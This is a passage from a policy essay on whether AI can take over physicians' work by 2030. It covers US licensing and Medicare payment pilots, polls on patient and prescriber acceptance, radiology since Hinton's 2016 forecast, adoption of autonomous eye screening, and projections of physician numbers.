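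Licensing is also based on the assumption that the holder stays much the same. That is reasonable for a physician, but a company can replace its model overnight. Regulators could re-evaluate the model after each update, but this would delay new versions. If each evaluation took three months and the developer released a new model every four, the licensed version would be out of date three-quarters of the time. Regulators could shorten the delay by rerunning the examination automatically and repeating supervised practice only when the results changed.

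Nurse practitioners offer a precedent for licensing in stages. Their profession began in 1965, and states gradually widened what they could prescribe and how independently they could work. Six decades later, more than half of the states, but not all, let them practise without a physician's supervision. AI could begin in the same way, with a licence to renew a few drugs. It might move faster, because one system's track record would count in every state. But physicians' associations opposed many of the extensions for nurse practitioners, and the AMA already opposes letting AI prescribe.

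### Who pays

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, mostly pays for services that clinicians perform or order. It has no billing category for a consultation without a clinician. The closest exception is the retinal test, which has had its own billing code for autonomous analysis since 2021, but that code doesn't cover the care that follows. Doctronic charges patients $4 instead, which would not work for managing heart failure.

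In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed a payment category called "Software as a Medical Service". The Becker's article *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* describes this as the agency's first attempt at a standard payment structure for software that analyses patient data and produces a diagnosis, risk score or treatment recommendation. Hospitals would receive temporary rates while CMS worked out a permanent method. The proposal concerns software that supports clinical decisions, according to the law firm Reed Smith, so adopting it would not by itself pay for AI that makes those decisions.

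A second programme, ACCESS, could matter more. This ten-year Medicare trial began in July 2026. It pays organisations to manage chronic conditions and "rewards health outcomes rather than required activities" (CMS, 2025). One target is to lower a patient's blood pressure by 10 mmHg. In the first period, an organisation earns the full payment only if at least half of its patients meet all their targets, according to Fierce Healthcare's *A deeper dive into the ACCESS Model*. The 150 participants include startups that market AI doctors.

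Payment by outcome rewards an organisation for using less of its clinicians' time. Suppose it receives $300 a year for a patient and its clinicians cost $150 an hour (both figures are invented). Two hours with the patient would use up the payment, while 15 minutes would leave $262.50 for software, other costs and profit. Under ordinary billing, the same organisation would lose income for every visit that AI replaced. ACCESS still requires participants to enrol in Medicare as providers, according to GovCIO Media's *CMS, FDA Launch Pilot Programs to Modernize Digital Health for Medicare*, so a company cannot simply bill for its software.

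The FDA has attached its own sandbox, a pilot called TEMPO, to ACCESS. The agency will not enforce the premarket authorisation requirement for selected devices while organisations use them in ACCESS and collect data. It plans to choose about ten manufacturers in each of four groups of conditions, and patients must consent, according to Orrick's *CMS and FDA Announce Initiatives to Expand Access to Digital Health Technologies* (2025). One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. TEMPO avoids Gerke's objection because the federal regulator is suspending its own rule, but Bressman's objection still applies, since patients use the product before anyone has finished testing it.

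### ADVOCATE

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a federal research funder, is trying to obtain all the federal permissions for one system. In January 2026 it announced ADVOCATE, a programme to build AI agents for heart disease that would write and modify prescriptions, among other tasks (American Hospital Association, 2026). ARPA-H has since chosen its teams. The four-year, $62.7 million programme concentrates on heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly.

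Heart failure suits the purpose. Patients do best on several drugs whose doses a clinician raises step by step while checking blood pressure, kidney function and potassium. Many never reach the full doses because appointments are scarce, and nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist. As with insulin, measurements taken after each dose change can guide the next one, though over weeks instead of minutes.

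Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc will each build an agent that talks to patients between visits. In Updoc's design, an LLM holds the conversation, but every action must pass a separate set of rules written by clinicians. Stanford University will build a supervisory AI that screens for unusual cases, applies rules, and then has another agent investigate whatever looks wrong. Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will test the agents in their health systems, and Kaiser plans to run randomised trials. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory will assess the results independently, which addresses Bressman's complaint that companies set their own tests.

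The patient-facing teams must apply for FDA authorisation within 24 months of their contracts, in 2028. They will also work with ARPA-H on how insurers could pay. ARPA-H estimates that the system would save $28 billion a year in heart failure alone if it works and many health systems adopt it. An FDA decision in 2029 would leave about a year for wider use before the end of 2030, and only for one condition.

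### Europe and Britain

The European Union also regulates clinical software as a device. Under its Medical Device Regulation, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a certificate from an independent body. Europe nonetheless certified generative AI before the United States, with an LLM-based assistant for doctors called Prof. Valmed in 2025. The EU's AI Act adds duties for such devices, including a design that lets people oversee the system, but this does not require a physician to approve each decision. Member states remain responsible for licensing doctors and paying for care.

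Britain reserves fewer acts for licensed professionals than American states do. Anyone in Britain may give medical advice without pretending to be a registered doctor, but only doctors and some other registered professionals, including some nurses and pharmacists, may prescribe prescription-only drugs. An AI that interviewed patients and suggested diagnoses would need approval as a device but not a licence, while a British equivalent of Doctronic would need a change in medicines law. Payment is less of an obstacle, because family practices receive much of their income per registered patient and would not lose it if AI replaced some visits.

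### The permissions to watch

The slow-adoption forecast would be wrong about the law if, by the end of 2029, one AI system could change patients' prescriptions without prior approval and had FDA authorisation, a Medicare payment and legal authority in states that hold most of the population. The ADVOCATE agents are the most likely candidates. State legislatures could easily be the slowest part of the process. The Texas legislature, for example, holds its regular session only in odd-numbered years and finishes by early June. If the FDA authorised a system in autumn 2029, Texas would not normally take up a bill to let it prescribe until January 2031.

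## Whether patients and clinicians accept AI in the doctor's place

People who want physicians to stay in charge expect patients to insist on a doctor, and people who expect slow adoption think reluctant patients and clinicians will hold AI back. Emanuel and his co-authors forecast which care will be best, so they could be right even if nobody wanted that care.

In surveys, most people want a doctor involved even if AI is more accurate. Yet about a third of American adults ask chatbots about their health, and about one in eight has done so in the past year without seeing a doctor afterwards. American prescribers are far more opposed than the public to AI that prescribes without a clinician's sign-off.

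### What people tell pollsters

Poll answers depend heavily on whether the question keeps a doctor involved. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked Americans whether AI was better or worse than people at a range of jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 American adults whom they would rely on if AI were provably better at reading scans. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults which tasks they would trust only to a human. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) asked 2,093 British adults about AI that helps doctors and about AI decisions that no professional reviews.

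| Poll | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Is AI better or worse than people at diagnosis? | 32% better, 32% worse |
| YouGov | Is AI better or worse than people at surgery? | 25% better, 42% worse |
| King's College London | Should the health service use AI to help with clinical decisions? | 37% support, 38% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University | If AI read scans more accurately than a human, whom would you rely on? | 81% both, 14% the human, 3% AI alone |
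| Verasight | For which tasks would you trust only a human? | 62.9% chose adjusting medicines |
| King's College London | When would you accept AI decisions that no professional reviews? | 36% never, 23% once AI is proven more accurate |

The Quinnipiac result is the hardest to reconcile with the expectation that patients will choose AI alone. If physicians' corrections make a good AI worse, the 81% of Americans who chose to have both picked the less accurate option. Some may not have believed the question's premise, and the question attached no extra cost or delay to having both.

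Poll respondents probably also imagine a better-rested doctor than the one they actually see. King's College London tested this by asking half its sample to compare AI with "a doctor" and the other half to compare it with a doctor "at the end of a long and busy shift". The share who trusted the doctor more than AI to predict strokes was 58% in the first group and 45% in the second. For spotting skin cancer in photographs, it was 51% and 40%. More people still trusted the tired doctor than the AI, and only 7% would want an approved AI to overrule their doctor if evidence showed it was more accurate.

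Some of these opinions look unsettled. Britons aged 18 to 24 were the age group most opposed to AI in clinical decisions (49%), yet only 21% of them said a professional must always review what AI decides, compared with 47% of people aged 65 and over. A poll for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024.

### What people do

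*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 American adults by the Pew Research Center. In the survey, 34% said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, including 25% who wanted to find out what was causing their symptoms and 15% who were deciding whether to see a doctor. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found 32% a few months earlier, so an estimate of about a third is fairly solid.

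Fewer people act on the AI's answer alone. In KFF's poll, 29% of adults had asked AI about their physical health in the past year, and 58% of those followed up with a clinician. About 12% of all adults therefore asked AI and did not follow up, and the share was 21% among adults under 30. Of those who asked about mental health, 42% followed up. In Britain, 15% of adults had used a chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another part of the health service.

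A person with a cold who skips the doctor loses nothing, so these figures don't measure harm. More worryingly, 21% of Britons who had asked AI about their health, or about 9% of all British adults, had decided against seeking professional advice because of something it told them. But 76% of the same users said a chatbot had encouraged them to seek professional advice at some point. The survey can't show whether chatbots send people to the doctor more than they keep them away.

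In the Ohio State poll, a much higher share, 51%, had relied on AI for an important health decision without consulting a professional. The university describes this as a share of the adults surveyed, but Pew and KFF found that only about a third of adults ask AI about health at all. The 51% is more likely a share of those who use AI.

Using a chatbot is also weak evidence of trusting it. In a late 2025 poll by West Health and Gallup, only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI's health information, and 11% had received advice they thought unsafe. Users can ask for free and ignore the answer, so a chatbot is more like a search engine than a replacement for a physician.

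Utah's prescribing services are a better test of acceptance, because the patient takes a medicine as a result. But a physician was still approving every Doctronic renewal in August, so its customers had not yet accepted a prescription that no doctor had seen. Utah has published how often physicians agreed with the AI, but not how many patients came back. Someone who got a 90-day renewal in December 2025 could have returned three times by now, so the repeat rate would be easy to calculate and would measure acceptance better than a satisfaction survey.

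Patients may also accept AI without knowing that it is being used. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, found in the same Pew survey that 46% of adults weren't sure whether their clinicians had used AI in their care. If AI made a diagnosis, 81% wanted to know, and 64% wanted to know if it ordered a refill. Hospitals that use AI without asking patients will meet little refusal, at least until patients find out.

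### The same advice under different labels

Labelling experiments keep the advice the same and change only the name on it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations about eating eggs with high cholesterol, chest discomfort, and freezing one's eggs, randomly attributing the advice to a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the nurse's advice as more credible, but whether the advice matched common sense mattered about as much, and sometimes more. They rated accurate but surprising advice lower, especially about chest discomfort. A doctor's name would presumably add at least as much credibility as a nurse's, though the experiment didn't test that.

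Participants who distrusted conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human nurse as less competent, than other participants did. People who already avoid doctors may therefore be the first to accept AI in the doctor's place.

In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists read psychological advice without knowing whether AI or an expert had written it. They could not tell the two apart and overall preferred AI's advice, but 93.55% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. This suggests that some of the preference for human care would remain however much AI improved.

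People are also less willing to see a doctor described as using AI. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a fictional physician. Willingness to book an appointment averaged 3.61 points when nothing mentioned AI, 3.15 when the physician used it to choose treatments, and 3.32 when the physician used it only for paperwork. Most patients say they want to be told about AI use, but a physician who tells them may lose some of them.

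People may resist medical AI because they think an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about them, an explanation that *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* credits to Longoni and colleagues. If so, an AI that asked good questions and remembered the answers might reduce that resistance more than one with better test scores.

### Cost, waiting and having no doctor

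Lack of access pushes some people towards AI. Among Americans who had used it for health, 19% told KFF that a major reason was not being able to afford a clinician, including 32% of those with household incomes under $40,000. Eighteen percent cited having no regular clinician or being unable to get an appointment. In Britain, where seeing a family doctor is free, 25% of users said they had been waiting too long for care.

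But in the Pew survey, 48% of upper-income adults used chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults, so cost does not explain overall use. Familiarity with the technology probably matters more, and many well-off users also see a doctor after asking a chatbot.

People's stated reasons also can't show what they would have done with a doctor available. Discrete choice experiments come closer to showing this by asking people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical services that differ in several ways, such as accuracy, price and waiting time. Researchers then calculate how much of one feature people would trade for another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, reviewed 27 such studies and found that effectiveness ranked first in 17 of 30 applications.

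*Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* reports an Australian experiment in which women would accept AI in place of one of the two human readers if their results came 10 days sooner. They would accept AI alone only if results came 39 days sooner, which is impossible because the usual wait is 14 days. Women would also wait about a week longer for a 5% gain in accuracy. If they traded time for accuracy at the same rate for larger gains, AI alone would have to be about 28% more accurate to make up for the missing human readers (39 ÷ 7 × 5). They would also wait 28 days longer for an algorithm owned by the government instead of a foreign, for-profit company.

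Waiting time therefore affects the choice, but no realistic time saving would be enough for cancer screening, though one may be enough for minor complaints. In the King's College London survey, 27% of respondents would accept unreviewed AI decisions for minor or non-urgent conditions, and 16% would accept them if doing so cut waiting times significantly.

### What prescribers would allow

"The Clinician's Veto", LaRocco and colleagues' survey on responsibility for AI's prescribing errors, also asked 136 American prescribers whether AI should prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Internal medicine was the most common specialty, and 86% of respondents already used AI at work.

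Prescribers could oppose, support or stay neutral on AI handling new prescriptions and refills, for low-risk and high-risk drugs. They answered separately for patients with and without complicated medical problems. Support was 5% or less for all new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, which Utah chose as the easiest place to start, support was 23.5% for patients without complicated problems and 14% for those with them.

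Prescribers were more open to AI that hands over uncertain cases. About 67% would not let AI prescribe unless it stopped and passed the case to a clinician whenever its confidence fell below a set level. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to choose that level. Prescribers thought handing over cases would improve safety only if the AI's confidence matched how often it was right, and they rated an AI with unreliable confidence as less safe than one that never handed over. That condition is hard to meet, and AMIE's confidence would not have met it.

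These clinicians may know something the public doesn't, or they may be protecting their jobs. Their support fell as the drugs and patients became riskier, which would be expected if they were drawing on expertise. Several raised specific problems, such as incomplete or outdated records. One pointed out that refill requests help clinicians notice when a patient is overdue for a visit.

But self-interest would produce nearly the same pattern. A new prescription often comes with a paid visit, while a renewal usually doesn't. If money were the only motive, clinicians would be glad to hand over renewals, and most were not. Fear of being blamed for AI's mistakes, the main theme of the written comments, fits better. That fear is also a kind of self-interest, but a change in liability law could remove it.

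The public has no income at stake, yet most Americans in the Verasight poll wanted a human to adjust their medicines. So a wish to protect jobs or income is not needed to explain opposition to AI, though it may add to it. A better test would ask salaried clinicians and those paid by the visit the same questions.

The sample is also narrow, coming mostly from one hospital system. Respondents chose to answer an emailed survey, and LaRocco and colleagues expect that the topic attracted people with negative views. The bias would have to be very large to hide majority support. But clinicians' opposition does not by itself block a service like Doctronic, which does not need the agreement of a patient's usual doctor.

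### Who gets the blame

Emanuel's claim about forgiveness has some experimental support. For *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) gave Americans the same scenarios with either a person or a machine responsible. Participants tended to judge people by their intentions and machines by their results, so after a patient's death a physician would get some credit for meaning well, and an AI would not.

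The evidence is different when a person and a machine share control. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, gave participants descriptions of crashes that killed a pedestrian. Participants put more blame on the driver who had erred, whether human or machine, but when both had erred they blamed the machine less. The King's College London survey found a similar pattern in medicine. Asked who would be most responsible if AI helped to read a scan and a problem was missed, 34% of Britons chose the clinician using it, 24% the hospital and only 6% the company that developed it.

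So Emanuel may be right about AI working alone, but a supervising physician would take much of the blame for a shared mistake. This gives AI companies another reason to keep a physician involved, and it gives physicians a reason to refuse. A proper test of the claim would compare a patient's death under a physician with the same death under AI alone, which neither the car experiment nor the British survey did.

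### Volunteers and everyone else

The patients who talked to AMIE in Boston viewed AI more favourably afterwards, but they had volunteered, and a physician was watching. In a hypothetical clinic where 10% of patients volunteer for a pilot and 90% of those volunteers are happy with it, acceptance among all the clinic's patients could be anywhere from 9% to 99%, depending on the views of those who didn't volunteer.

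Older people, who need the most care, are the least likely to volunteer. Only 17% of Americans aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 44% of those under 30. Reluctance among older people may fade as those who grew up with chatbots age, but not by 2030.

Being ill doesn't seem to make people much keener on AI alone. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* reviewed nine studies of whether patients preferred AI alone or a physician who uses AI. Most preferred the physician, though some would trust AI alone if it were more accurate. In *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, patients about to consent to surgery chose between a physician and an AI with "significantly better quality of information, but without human physician contact". On average they preferred the physician, and their preference did not change during the consultation.

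Patients who use AI because the nearest appointment is three months away are a separate case. Their lack of access is a good reason to offer AI, but their use of it doesn't show that they would choose it over a doctor. If most patients who use AI do so because they have no alternative, the result will look like Wachter's "economy class".

A fair test would offer every patient with a given need, such as a prescription renewal or a sore throat, a choice between a physician and an AI whose decisions nobody reviews. Researchers would randomly vary the physician's price and waiting time, then record what the same patients chose the next time. About 1,100 patients in each age group would be enough to estimate the share choosing AI to within three percentage points. If most patients, including those over 65, still chose AI when the physician was as cheap and quick to see, patients' reluctance would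 be only a minor obstacle. If they chose AI only when the physician was expensive or slow to see, the AMA would be right that people want a doctor, and AI's share of the work would depend on how many people can get one.

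## How fast medicine adopts AI, and what happens to physicians' jobs

The slow-adoption forecast depends most on how fast medicine adopts AI, because it would be wrong if health systems adopted autonomous AI within a year or two of its being ready. Emanuel and his co-authors forecast when it will be ready (2030), but not when health systems will use it. The AMA expects physicians to keep their role, which could be true even if hospitals needed far fewer of them.

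So far, physicians have quickly adopted AI that they supervise, but clinics have barely used AI that diagnoses on its own. A famous forecast predicted that AI would have overtaken physicians in radiology by now, but the United States has more radiologists than in 2016 and a shortage of them. Some of the reasons for this apply less well to LLMs than to the software of that time.

### Hinton's forecast

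In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a machine learning conference in Toronto that people "should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists. The fuller quotation in The New Republic includes a hedge, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already", but both deadlines have now passed.

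The economist Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, separates Hinton's prediction about AI from his advice to stop training radiologists, because the advice could be wrong even if the prediction was right. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports Hinton's 2025 explanation that he meant only image analysis, and says he now expects radiologists to work with AI.

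Part of the prediction came true early. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a program trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. It takes less than a second per scan. American regulators have since authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, about 81% of them for radiology, according to Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

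But pneumonia is only one of many things a chest X-ray can show. In the Danish test, software that signs off normal X-rays cleared only about 8.5% of films, and Emanuel and his co-authors still exempt radiology from their forecast. Good early results have also failed to hold up before. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites the mammography software of the early 2000s. Initial studies credited it with finding up to 20% more cancers, but later research found no tangible benefit to women.

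The advice to stop training radiologists has held up much worse. Most of the figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez, and the Mayo Clinic figure comes from Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*.

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Active radiologists in the United States | Up about 10% in ten years |
| Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota | Up 55% between 2016 and 2025, to 400 |
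| Average pay | $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year |
| Case loads | Up 25% from 2018 to early 2025 |
| Advertised posts | 7,469 in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days |

Case loads grew faster than the number of radiologists, so each one has more to read. A 9% pay rise in one year is what one would expect when hospitals compete for too few radiologists.

The forecast may have made the shortage a little worse. In *Is AI Threatening Physicians' Livelihood?*, Halamka and Cerrato cite findings that 20% of Canadian medical students and 50% of British ones were avoiding radiology because they feared AI, and that 44% of American students would think twice about it. American radiology programmes are still among the most competitive, so they did not run out of applicants. But a student who entered medical school in 2016 finished radiology training in about 2025, during the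 shortage. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would have noticed the mistake about now, and correcting it would have taken most of another decade.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Most of the software was narrow. A radiologist at the Mayo Clinic helped develop a tool that saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, co-founded a company whose software drafts the conclusions of reports and saves close to an hour a shift. Each tool saves a lot of time on one step, but a person still has to look at the rest of the scan.

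General-purpose models weaken this explanation more than any other. One LLM can question the patient, interpret the blood tests, suggest a diagnosis and write the letter, so a hospital doesn't need a separate product for each step. The evidence that such models can read scans unaided is much more limited than the evidence on written cases. AuntMinnie's *The John Henry Generation* forecasts that AI in radiology will start as a second reader, then read alone overnight and in emergencies, and reach complex MRI scans last.

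A second reason is that, by law, Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The rule protects radiologists from LLMs as well as it did from CheXNet, because it applies however good the AI is. Congress or the agencies could change it, though, and payment rules elsewhere in medicine have begun to shift.

The physician's final read also has a medical argument behind it. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Smithsonian's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* that even an AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a person would not. A radiologist therefore has to check every answer. According to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026), this checking takes so much effort that AI has not yet eased radiologists' workloads.

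Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other physicians and monitor patients, and some thread instruments through blood vessels. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when a machine automates one or two parts of such a job, people spend more time on the other parts. In the same way, accountants stayed in work after spreadsheets arrived by moving from routine sums to advice.

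Herpfer's argument is convincing about the role but weaker about the number of jobs. It assumes that AI can't do the remaining tasks, and that there is enough demand for them to fill the hours it frees. Unlike a spreadsheet, which could not advise a client, an LLM can answer a surgeon's question about a scan report, at least in writing, so it may take over some of the work that radiologists were supposed to expand into. Procedures are safer for now. Herpfer makes an exception for AI that can do everything a person can.

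The last reason is that cheaper and faster scans lead physicians to order more of them. But some of the growth in scanning has other causes. Older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and physicians order some scans to protect themselves against lawsuits, so AI can't account for all of the 25% rise in case loads. If AI cuts radiologists' time per scan by 30%, the number of scans must rise by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43) for hospitals to need as many radiologists as before.

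Over the past decade, every additional scan still went to a radiologist because software could not complete the reading alone and payment rules would not have allowed it to. Rising demand protected radiologists' jobs only because AI tools were narrow and a radiologist legally had to sign off. Rising demand would not protect any physician from an AI system that was able and allowed to work alone, because the additional work would go to the system.

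### Autonomous eye screening since 2018

The retinal software IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, shows how quickly clinics adopt AI that is allowed to work alone. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and by January 2021 it had most of what the newer systems lack, including its own billing code.

Many patients with diabetes were missing eye examinations that AI could do. Only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had the recommended yearly examination in one American study, and 30–40% did in smaller health systems and low-income city populations, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*.

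Insurance claims are a good measure of real use because clinics seldom fail to bill for an examination. Wu and Wu's team found 15,097 claims for AI screening for diabetic eye disease between January 2021 and June 2023, in a database that holds roughly 40% of American insurance claims. Scaled up to the whole country, that is about 38,000 examinations in two and a half years, while nearly 30 million Americans have diagnosed diabetes. The estimate is rough because the database mostly covers people under 65.

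In *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, Hutton (2024) reports its yearly rate of use among nearly five million patients with diabetes at 62 health care organisations. The table shows this rate alongside billing for all AI services from Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues' *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (2026), and Morton's report on radiologists.

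| What clinics billed for | First year | 2023 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous eye screening, per 100,000 patients with diabetes | 58.0 (2021) | 58.6 | Hutton |
| All AI services to Medicare patients | 4,135 (2018) | 157,956 | Manatt |
| All AI services to commercially insured adults | 335 (2018) | 6,939 | Zhang and colleagues |
| AI services that radiologists billed to Medicare | 1,507 (2018) | 53,586 | Morton |

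Five years after the FDA's decision, fewer than one in 1,000 patients with diabetes had the autonomous test each year, and the rate had barely changed in the two years since clinics could first bill for it. Over the same two years, the use of retinal photographs read remotely by people rose by 185%. Clinics were evidently willing to photograph patients' eyes, but they mostly relied on people to read the images.

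Use of the services in the other rows grew very fast from almost nothing. Those rows mainly reflect one product, which calculates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a scan and accounted for three quarters of the commercially insured services. A clinical trial at the Mayo Clinic may also have inflated the Medicare total for 2023. Even so, only about 105,000 Medicare patients, or roughly one in 600, received any AI service that year. Radiologists were paid for less than a third of the AI services they billed to Medicare in 2023, which probably discouraged them from using more.

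The obstacles to AI eye screening were mostly ordinary. Medicare paid $45.36 for the test in 2021, and some researchers calculated that a clinic might lose money on every patient. Staff had to obtain consent, and poor lighting or a slow internet connection could spoil the examination. Medical AI was more common in well-resourced places. Among postcodes with an academic hospital, 71% had at least one bill for medical AI of any kind, compared with 9% of other postcodes.

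All these figures stop in 2023, and use may have grown since. The maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. If each clinic examined one patient every working day, the total would be about 250,000 examinations a year, many times the rate that the claims imply. Either most of those clinics seldom use the system or use has grown a lot.

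Specialists have not lost work where clinics use AI. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026), a study of 3,745 adults with diabetes at Johns Hopkins primary care sites, associates the screening programme with more at-risk patients going for eye care. The software found people who had not been getting eye exams and sent them to an ophthalmologist.

### What physicians use now

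AI that leaves the decision to a physician has spread far more quickly. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of the 1,692 American physicians who responded in January and February said they used at least one AI tool, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The often-quoted figure that 81% use AI at work also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

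Physicians still use AI mostly for paperwork and reading. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% of all respondents, or roughly a quarter of AI users, used it to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. Among those who thought AI-assisted diagnosis relevant to their work, 45% already used it or expected to by the end of 2026.

The survey relies on volunteers, who may be keener on AI than their colleagues, and it counts a physician who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as one who uses it for every patient. Those weaknesses cannot explain the contrast with eye screening, where an authorised autonomous test stayed below 0.1% of the patients it was meant for, while use of supervised tools rose from 38% to 72% of physicians in three years.

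### When AI fills a gap and when it removes jobs

The Association of American Medical Colleges projected in 2024 that the United States would be short 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. Its model compares the expected supply of physicians, after new training and retirements, with the number needed to care for a growing and ageing population. Its scenarios vary the retirement age, working hours, the number of training places and the use of nurse practitioners, but none includes AI doing a large part of physicians' work.

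The upper figure deserves some caution. In 2021 the association projected a shortage of up to 124,000 physicians by 2034, so its upper estimate fell by nearly a third in three years. The association also represents medical schools and teaching hospitals, which want the government to pay for more training places.

If the shortage does arrive, AI could fill it without costing anyone a job, up to a point. The number of physicians needed is

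care that patients receive × physician time per unit of care

Suppose there are a million physicians in 2036 and, at today's pace of work, patients need 1,086,000. (The million is a round number.)

| Physician time that AI saves | Physicians needed | Compared with the million available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,086,000 | 86,000 too few |
| 8% | 999,000 | About right |
| 20% | 869,000 | 131,000 too many |
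| 48% | 565,000 | 435,000 too many |

AI that saves more than about 8% of physicians' time would eliminate even the largest projected shortage. Any further saving would reduce the number of physicians' jobs unless patients received more care that takes physicians' time. The last row uses the 48% saving from the invented 50-hour week, and at that level patients would have to receive 77% more care than the association projects to keep all million physicians busy.

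Some increase in care is very likely, because some patients do not get the care they need, such as eye tests for people with diabetes. The survey respondents seem to expect relief more than unemployment, since 70% thought AI could ease burnout by taking over some clinical tasks. But the effect on physicians' jobs depends heavily on who does the extra work. At Johns Hopkins, the software's findings led to visits with specialists. If a chatbot treated a million people with sore throats who had no doctor, those people would be better off, but physicians would gain almost no work.

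Jobs would also disappear slowly at first. If 3% of physicians left the profession each year (an invented rate) and hospitals stopped replacing them on 1 January 2027, about 11% of posts would be gone by the end of 2030 (1 − 0.97⁴). To cut more than half of the posts by then, employers would have to dismiss hundreds of thousands of physicians while many areas have too few. New graduates would be the first to feel a real fall in demand, as hospitals offered fewer training places.

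### Forecasts with dates

Forecasters have used very different methods to predict when AI could do physicians' work, or how many physicians there will be.

In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would be able to do various jobs. The researchers' combined answers gave a 50% chance of AI working as a surgeon by 2053. In a 2023 version of the survey, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance of every occupation being fully automated until 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording.

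The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of jobs for physicians and surgeons will grow by about 3% from 2024 to 2034. It bases its projections on the growth of each industry and the mix of jobs within it, and it generally assumes that new technology will change employment as gradually as it has in the past. Its projection therefore isn't evidence that AI will change physicians' employment slowly.

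| Forecast | Made in | Method | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 2016 | Personal judgment | AI reads scans better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016 | Survey of AI researchers | 50% chance that AI can work as a surgeon by 2053 |
| Association of American Medical Colleges | 2024 | Model of supply and demand | Shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036 |
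| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2025 | Industry growth and job mix | About 3% more physicians' jobs in 2034 than in 2024 |
| Emanuel and his co-authors | 2026 | Review of recent studies | AI alone likely ready for some thinking workflows by 2030 |

Physicians also disagree about whether AI could replace them. The share who believe it could ranges from 6% to 78% across 40 studies that Halamka and Cerrato cite. Physicians who know less about AI tend to be more worried.

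Forecasts of what AI can do go out of date quickly. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so in late 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines will do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier. Medical AI has moved as fast, going from worse than physicians on one hospital's cases in 2024 to better than them in 2026. Views of medical AI formed in 2023 were therefore based on systems that had not yet reached a physician's level on such cases.

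Forecasts of adoption have held up better, because payment codes, training posts and clinic routines change at about the same pace whether the software is good or very good. Hinton's main mistake was to infer what would happen to jobs from a prediction about accuracy. Official forecasters may be making the opposite mistake by assuming that jobs will follow their old trend however capable AI becomes.

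### Whether this time differs

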